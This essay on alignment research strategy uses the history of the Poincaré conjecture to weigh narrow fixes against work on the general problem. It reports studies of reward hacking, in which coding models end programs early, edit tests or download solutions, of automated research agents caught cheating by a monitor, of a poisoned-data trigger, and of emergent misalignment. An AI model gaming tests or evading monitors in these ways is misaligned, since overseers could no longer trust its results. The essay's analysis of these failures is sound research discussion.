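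Real colleagues have since given a stronger reply, that AI has developed too gradually to fit what Soares predicts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news article from 2026, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been very smooth and new models are too expensive, and improve too slowly during training, for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, also says that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models. This is good evidence about existing models, but Soares's prediction is about a later stage, and smooth progress so far can make a sudden change then only somewhat less likely.

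### Does alignment need an insight?

*Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022) proposes a test for research directions. Anyone who has made a major breakthrough should be able to explain its central idea so that listeners think it would be a big insight if true, even if they don't believe it yet. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes easily.

Ngo applied the test to eight ideas, most of them from well-known alignment proposals, and found none strong enough for the hard version of the problem. One idea is to break a complicated task into small pieces so that people can check each one. He had become less impressed by this because people already do it whenever they evaluate anything. He thought the real insight would have to be about *how* to break tasks up, and he saw little progress on that. He asked researchers to state which part of a proposal addresses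 the hard part of the problem, or to say openly that the proposal is meant only for a world in which alignment is fairly easy.

In ordinary machine learning, people often get good results by trying things without a strong idea. Ngo thinks alignment is different because the optimisation that makes a system generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment by default. Researchers without a powerful insight are then more likely to produce a proposal whose flaw they can no longer see than one that works.

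He named some exceptions to his rule. Alan Turing's imaginary computing machine might have looked like a complicated mess before he proved anything with it, and quantum theory started from a hack that made the equations work. He also allowed that alignment might turn out to be an engineering problem, in which case cautiously scaling existing methods could produce AI systems that solve the full problem for us.

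Eric Drexler, replying to Ngo, argued that alignment is inherently engineering because it is an attempt to make something, not to understand something that already exists. In his view, engineers solved the hard problem of spaceflight without any special insight. Other engineers took computers from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics by improving and combining many components, and he wrote that it would be a mistake to ask which component solved the hard problem.

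When a rocket blew up, however, engineers could see the failure, look for the faulty part and build another rocket. Drexler's comparison holds for alignment as long as failures are visible and people survive them, which Soares doubts and Garriga-Alonso expects. Soares also objects to Drexler's picture of future AI, in which many specialised services each do a bounded task. He expects that either the services will be too limited to matter or one of them will be general enough to raise the whole alignment problem again. Drexler told Ngo that he meant the picture as a description of the setting in which people might have to find a solution, and had never offered it as the solution itself.

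Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought Ngo's test was too strict because it was based on how ideas look in hindsight. He predicted that almost any great insight, traced back far enough, depended on a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea at the time. A researcher who applied the test then would have rejected that step. One of Shimi's examples is Galileo, whose work included redefining "at rest" and "moving" to fit a moving Earth. To people at the time, this could have looked like changing the rules.

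Shimi had set out the same view in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay for the alignment company Conjecture. He took the phrase in the title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem by proving the conjecture that Shimura and Taniyama had formulated.

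Ngo liked the objection. He was bothered that newcomers couldn't tell whether a researcher was claiming to have an idea big enough to solve alignment or merely the best direction they had found so far. He would be happy if his post only made people say which they meant. Shimi agreed. Ngo did not accept the charge of hindsight, since Darwin's central idea came decades before his mature theory. He did agree with another commenter that collecting data makes sense when no clear theory exists, and he added to his post that experiments on more advanced systems are one way to find the insights he wants. The test had become a much weaker guide to what people should work on than it first appeared.

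### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on an attempt to have AI agents, instead of human researchers, fix narrow failures. The ten failures included sycophancy, prompt injection, deception, power seeking, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. For each failure, the agents had to improve a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The agents ran on Anthropic's much larger model Claude Opus 4.8.

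1. Four agents survey the published research on the failure.
2. Five other agents work in parallel. Each chooses a method, describes it in a short paper and writes the code.
3. A monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that copies answers from a stronger model or uses data from the tests.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it.
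5. The agents start again with a new proposal, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

A method's score on a test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. If a model sticks to the truth in 60 cases out of 100 before training and 80 afterwards, the method scores 50 per cent. Each failure has three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. With two tests, a method that scores 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 50 per cent. A method therefore has to work on all the tests to score well overall. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

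The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. In every case, the top method also helped on an extra test the agents had never seen. The selected methods did better than no training in almost all of the longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. Some of these reductions were modest. In two side experiments on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed about 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

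None of this needed the kind of insight Ngo had asked for. Most methods were variations on published ones, and 98 per cent of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Even for one narrow failure, they had to target several versions of it at once to find a fix that generalised.

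For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their performance.

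The comparison heavily favours the agents. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had very little to beat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison, but they take it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. An agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

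A second monitor, which read the records after each run, found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. No reported method came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Do the fixes hold in stronger models?

Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the methods still improved them. Because they retrained each larger model, this result shows that a method can work at more than one size, but not that the improvements in a given model last as that model becomes more capable. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

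A second experiment came closer to the situation that worries Soares and Wentworth. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (158 against 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability). The agent could create training data but could not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 per cent.

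The early version had already received some training with alignment in mind, so the agent did not start from nothing. The agent also chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which tends to inflate the chosen solution's score. The gap in ability between the two models was tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligent system.

This experiment also bears on Greenblatt's claim that the parts of a field can combine freely. Fixing one alignment failure can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues had the agent work on all ten together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. The check would be unnecessary if the parts combined freely. But the agent found a solution that passed it, so the conflicts were manageable, at least among ten failures that researchers could measure.

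No experiment can yet show whether current alignment methods will work on systems beyond human level, so there are only opinions. Leike told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt said that much of what works now will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. None of the three is a committed opponent of narrow work or thinks it is pointless, and Greenblatt had defended it against Wentworth.

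*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AIs doing it don't sabotage it. On tasks where people can't reliably judge the results, the research might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that their next system was aligned when it wasn't. This is worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have failed can stop. Wentworth had raised much the same worry about slop.

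Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this danger, since tests fixed in advance decided what counted as success. They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to judge. If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no test for the agents to work toward. Other failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so one experiment would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training allowed in their study. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure.

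## Does the Poincaré case carry over to alignment?

An alignment researcher could take the history of the Poincaré conjecture as advice to leave narrow subproblems alone. The argument has four steps:

1. A special problem, the Poincaré conjecture, resisted direct attack for almost a century and then fell to a general method.
2. It did so because the special hypothesis, that every loop can shrink to a point, gave little help at the hardest steps.
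3. Narrow subproblems in alignment are like this.
4. Researchers should therefore put their effort into the general alignment problem.

The mathematics supports step 1 and most of step 2. Step 3 holds for only some subproblems, and step 4 would not follow even if step 3 held for all of them.

### A general method, but not the general theorem

Step 1 is accurate as long as we don't confuse the general method with the general theorem. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton-Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Qin, Liao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a Lean-checked proof of the conjecture. The proof takes the short route through surgery and finite extinction, without proving geometrization.

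A defender of narrow work can object that step 1 is then a reason to use general methods, not to work on the general problem. One answer is that working on the general problem tends to lead people to general methods. Perelman named geometrization as his goal, and anyone who has to handle every closed 3-manifold can't rely on an assumption about loops. But Hamilton probably found his equation without aiming at either conjecture, so working on the general problem is not the only way to find a general method.

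### Why the direct attacks failed

In the outline by Qin and colleagues, the proof needs the assumption about loops only to show that the flow ends and, in the last step, to rule out every possible piece except the 3-sphere. Edwin Moise's preliminary theorem that every closed 3-manifold has a smooth structure, which allows the use of calculus, does not depend on the assumption either.

This shows that the assumption did little to help people using the Ricci flow. Step 2 makes the stronger claim that it explains the earlier failures, but a remark by Tao suggests another explanation. He compares the flow with older combinatorial methods, in which a topologist divides a manifold into tetrahedra and simplifies the pattern one move at a time. The flow is in many ways "dumber", but it has quantities that only rise or only fall, such as Perelman's W. Combinatorial moves are less natural geometrically,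 and Tao thinks they add noise that hides such quantities, which makes it hard to prove that the simplifying ever stops.

If this is why the direct attacks failed, the same tools would have failed on Thurston's conjecture too, and the topologists needed new tools more than a new problem. Both explanations imply that focusing on loops was a mistake, but they suggest different strategies for somebody who is stuck. Hamilton's work is slight evidence for Tao's explanation, because he introduced the new tool while working on a narrow problem.

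### The same history as a case for narrow work

Hamilton's 1982 theorem covered only manifolds of positive Ricci curvature, but it showed for the first time what the flow could do. He then studied surfaces and two special classes of four-dimensional manifolds. He first carried out surgery on one of these classes, using a method that Perelman later adapted. Cao and Zhu note that Bing-Long Chen and Zhu have since extended Perelman's results to the same four-dimensional manifolds, so the general method also helped with the earlier special case.

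The proof of the Poincaré conjecture also had its own short ending, finite extinction, which Tao calls the "shortcut". He points out that it needs a less demanding quantity than the rest of the proof, where Perelman had to find quantities that stay informative under any magnification. The extinction argument doesn't magnify anything, so the quantity it uses, the width, only has to shrink to zero in finite time.

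On this reading, mathematicians developed the method by working on narrow problems and completed the proof with a narrow argument. That is a fair account of Hamilton's work, but it doesn't justify working on every narrow problem. Positive Ricci curvature is an assumption about the metric, which the flow changes. It rules out pinching necks, so Hamilton could see the method succeed before he had to deal with them. Necks can still pinch in a simply connected manifold, so Poincaré's problem included the difficulty that Hamilton's method could not yet handle.

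Hamilton's equation also makes sense without positive curvature, so he still had a method when he dropped the assumption. A narrow problem can therefore be a good step towards a general one if its assumption postpones the main difficulty and the method does not depend on it. Such problems are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance.

### Which narrow problems resemble Poincaré's?

An AI system that was aligned in general would not cheat on tests or flatter its users, so solving the general problem would solve the narrow ones, just as Thurston's conjecture implies Poincaré's. But step 3 also requires that the features that make a subproblem narrow give little help in solving it, and those features help a great deal when researchers can measure a failure. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested reduced all ten failures they worked on, because benchmarks could score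 every attempt. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with tasks such as scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't reliably judge.

Someone who accepts step 3 may answer that this progress was easy only because the benchmarks gave researchers a ready-made test, when the hard part is judging a system without one. This may well be true of the ten failures. They would then be less like the Poincaré conjecture, which was narrow but still contained the hard part, than like Hamilton's case of positive curvature, which was narrow and easier. Work on them will help with the general problem only if its methods carry over.

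Step 4 is also weak because it treats a whole field as one person with one decision to make. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who posts as Buck, described two extremes in the discussion under a forum post, *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (Buck, 2020). At one extreme, some problems are vastly more important than others, and people should work on those whatever their talents. At the other, nobody can tell which problems matter, and people should work on whatever they do best. He thought some directions in AI safety were much more promising than others, but that talent should usually decide between projects within a single cause. In the Poincaré case, Bing would probably not have discovered the Ricci flow even if somebody had told him to think about all 3-manifolds.

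### Young problems and old ones

The same discussion, in May and June 2020, produced an argument for working on the general problem that does not depend on step 3. Buck had argued in his post that researchers should be able to explain how their work could lead to a good outcome. He had once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help align powerful systems if it went as well as possible, and the researcher had not really thought about it.

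Jeff Kaufman replied that much of mathematics does not work like this, because people play with ideas they don't understand in order to understand them. Max Daniel agreed, and thought that someone who wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis would do badly by working only on things with a clear path to a proof. He also mentioned squaring the circle, the problem of using a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. It took about 2,000 years and modern number theory to settle the question. Daniel suggested that if everyone who worked on it had needed a plan, they might have kept drawing circles and never developed the number theory.

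Kaufman then pointed out that attacking the Riemann hypothesis directly looked like a bad idea because so many people had already tried. The first people to consider the problem had probably done so too, and reasonably. Daniel agreed and saw that this might support Buck, since alignment is a young problem that may be worth attacking directly. He added the example of the Weil conjectures in number theory. André Weil stated them in 1949, and mathematicians proved them within a few decades by a fairly direct route. They had known some of the main steps from the start.

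Fermat's Last Theorem fits both sides of the argument. Buck noted that Andrew Wiles worked towards a proof for seven years after seeing that a recent result might lead to one. Daniel replied that the same strategy would have failed fifty years earlier, because the necessary concepts did not exist. He suggested that a field may need to alternate between direct attempts when new tools appear and indirect work when those tools stop helping.

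The Poincaré conjecture follows this pattern fairly well. When Whitehead tried to prove it in 1934, he had few failures to learn from, so a direct attempt was reasonable. By the late 1960s, after Papakyriakopoulos, Bing and Stallings had tried, there was much less reason to make another attempt of the same type. But we can infer from a problem's age only how many approaches have failed, not whether the right tool exists yet. Even the best direct attempt in 1904 could not have used the Ricci flow, because it had not been invented.

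In alignment, the argument from age doesn't favour the general problem over the narrow ones. The general problem is young, but so are many of the failures of current models, and attacking those directly is just as reasonable. Daniel drew opposite conclusions from the immaturity of the field. He thought the best defence of Buck's position was that nobody yet knows which research habits work in alignment, so there is no good alternative to having a plan. Another participant, Edo Arad, recommended choosing subproblems close to the final goal, because people who want to get better at climbing stairs should practise climbing stairs. Daniel replied that alignment might be an exception, since it may be unclear which of its subproblems are close. He thought this was already less true in 2020 than ten years earlier.

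Squaring the circle was another of Daniel's exceptions, because nobody working on it could tell in advance which other problems were closely related. Buck said he would love to see a careful study of historical examples. The Poincaré conjecture is one, but a single case can't show how often each strategy works.

### How the two fields differ

Thurston's conjecture was an exact statement about every closed 3-manifold. One exception would have refuted it, and by 1982 he had proved it for a large class of them. Alignment has no comparable statement. Carlsmith's definition sets out what would count as success but does not predict how any particular system will behave. The lack of such a statement counts against step 4, since people who work on the general problem do not have an agreed target. But it does not simply favour fixing narrow failures, because Thurston arrived at his conjecture by working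 out many examples, and the closest equivalent in alignment would be to study many failures in search of a pattern.

Mathematicians can also check whether they have succeeded. Qin and colleagues report that their Lean proof of Poincaré's conjecture relies only on three standard axioms and contains no unproved steps. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" tells the program to accept a step for the time being without a proof. Buck's post used it as a metaphor, saying that researchers should know where the "sorrys" are in the argument that their work is useful. No program can find these gaps in an argument about alignment research. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Qin and colleagues note that people still have to review the definitions and hypotheses to know what the theorem means.

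Nobody has a checker for general solutions, which is a reason to work on narrow problems, where researchers can at least run tests. But a clean test result is much weaker evidence than a checked proof. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user said "I feel bored on a fishing trip", instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Someone who asked only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the model was safe.

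The 3-manifolds that Perelman studied in 2002 were the same ones Poincaré had asked about, but AI systems change while people study them. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model it trains becomes more capable. This favours general methods, which don't depend on the details of today's models, over patches. But a general theory about systems that nobody has built may turn out not to fit them.

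Mathematicians also had no deadline. Twenty years passed between Hamilton's first paper on the flow and Perelman's, and a false proof usually only wasted some of its author's time and embarrassed them. If dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, a general programme that takes twenty years will be too late. That is a strong reason for some people to work on whatever makes the next systems safer. However, a short deadline also leaves less time to spend on fixes that later systems will outgrow, so it isn't a reason to do narrow work that stops being useful within a year or two. A false solution could also lead a developer to release a dangerous system, so researchers have more reason than mathematicians did to prefer problems where they can tell if they have failed.

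### Three questions, tried on reward hacking

Since step 3 depends on the subproblem, a researcher has to examine each one separately. The history suggests three questions:

- Does the narrow assumption make the hard step easier?
- Would the method still work without the assumption?
- Is there a general claim behind the problem that has evidence of its own?

Assuming that the space is simply connected, as the Poincaré conjecture does, hardly made the hard step of the Ricci flow proof easier. The method also works without that assumption, and it helped prove the more general geometrization conjecture. In Smale's work on higher dimensions, the extra dimensions made the hard step much easier, but his method needed them, so it did not help with dimension three.

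Reward hacking in coding tasks, where a model earns a high score in training without doing the task, is a good subproblem to try them on. Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests. The model can cheat by ending the program before the tests run, editing the tests or downloading a published solution. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not proof of cheating, so researchers also have to look at how the model got its result.

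#### Does working with code make the hard step easier?

Cheating is much easier to detect and prevent when the model works inside a sealed copy of a software project, where researchers can record every command it gives. The Qwen Team had already removed later versions of the code from each project's history, because these could reveal the answer, and had cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. They then added an AI judge to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and a monitor that checks the record of the model's actions for cheating. With both in place, the share of benchmark tasks that the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent.

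It helps less with the deeper difficulty of making the reward match what the user wanted. A coding task comes with tests, but somebody still has to judge whether they are the right ones. The AI judge in *The Verification Horizon* had to decide whether each task's tests matched its instructions. Compared with human labels, its best score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms was about 81 per cent, even when it could see the correct solution. On the easier question of whether the instructions were clear, its best score was about 95 per cent.

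#### Would the methods work outside coding?

Most repairs to one coding environment would do little for the next. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents whose developers made 305 fixes in 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. One collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left model solutions where the agents could find them. Some of the fixes repaired broken tasks instead of closing loopholes. For work that tests can't cover, the Qwen Team had to build different checks, including an AI agent that tries out a finished web page in a browser, and signals drawn from the reactions of real users.

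Step 4 suggests starting instead with a general method that ought to cover coding as a special case. Khursheed, Morris and Roger tried this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution with a rule against gaming any evaluation, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Without the constitution, the model's rate of cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during the coding training did not reduce the cheating.

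The general training still helped, because these models cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike the ones they had practised. But a rule worded to cover every evaluation may have little effect on a model that earns rewards for breaking it. Perelman's method was general in a stronger sense, since his proof of each step covered every closed 3-manifold. In practice, developers combine general and narrow methods. For example, the Chinese company Xiaomi added alignment data earlier in training for its model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) and also cleaned up the coding environments.

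#### Is there a general claim with evidence of its own?

The best candidate is the finding that a model that learns to cheat on code also behaves worse in unrelated ways. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to misbehave in other situations, such as one where it could fabricate evidence against a colleague. This did not happen in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

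Jose and Stastny largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. They then tried to teach the same idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers agreed with the documents, but after it learned to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on them. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

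Inoculation prompting has some of the promise of Hamilton's method because it does not depend on anything special about code. But the evidence for it is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another group that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can leave misalignment that reappears when a prompt resembles the one used in training, even if the two prompts have opposite meanings. Their experiments used a different type of training, and the problem was smaller in the versions closest to how developers train coding models.

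The general claim is less secure than Thurston's was in 1982. The poisonous recipes show that the effect is not limited to coding, and other researchers have found it in many models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes its cause as contested, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect could depend on superficial features of the training data. In the latter's experiments, a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Thurston could list the possible geometries before anybody examined a new manifold, but nobody can yet predict how far a new case of cheating will spread or whether a particular fix will hold.

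Repairing coding environments improves today's models, but there is little reason to expect the repairs to help with the general alignment problem. Using coding tasks to find out why cheating spreads is more likely to help, because the tests make cheating easy to see and the question would still matter for systems that never write code.
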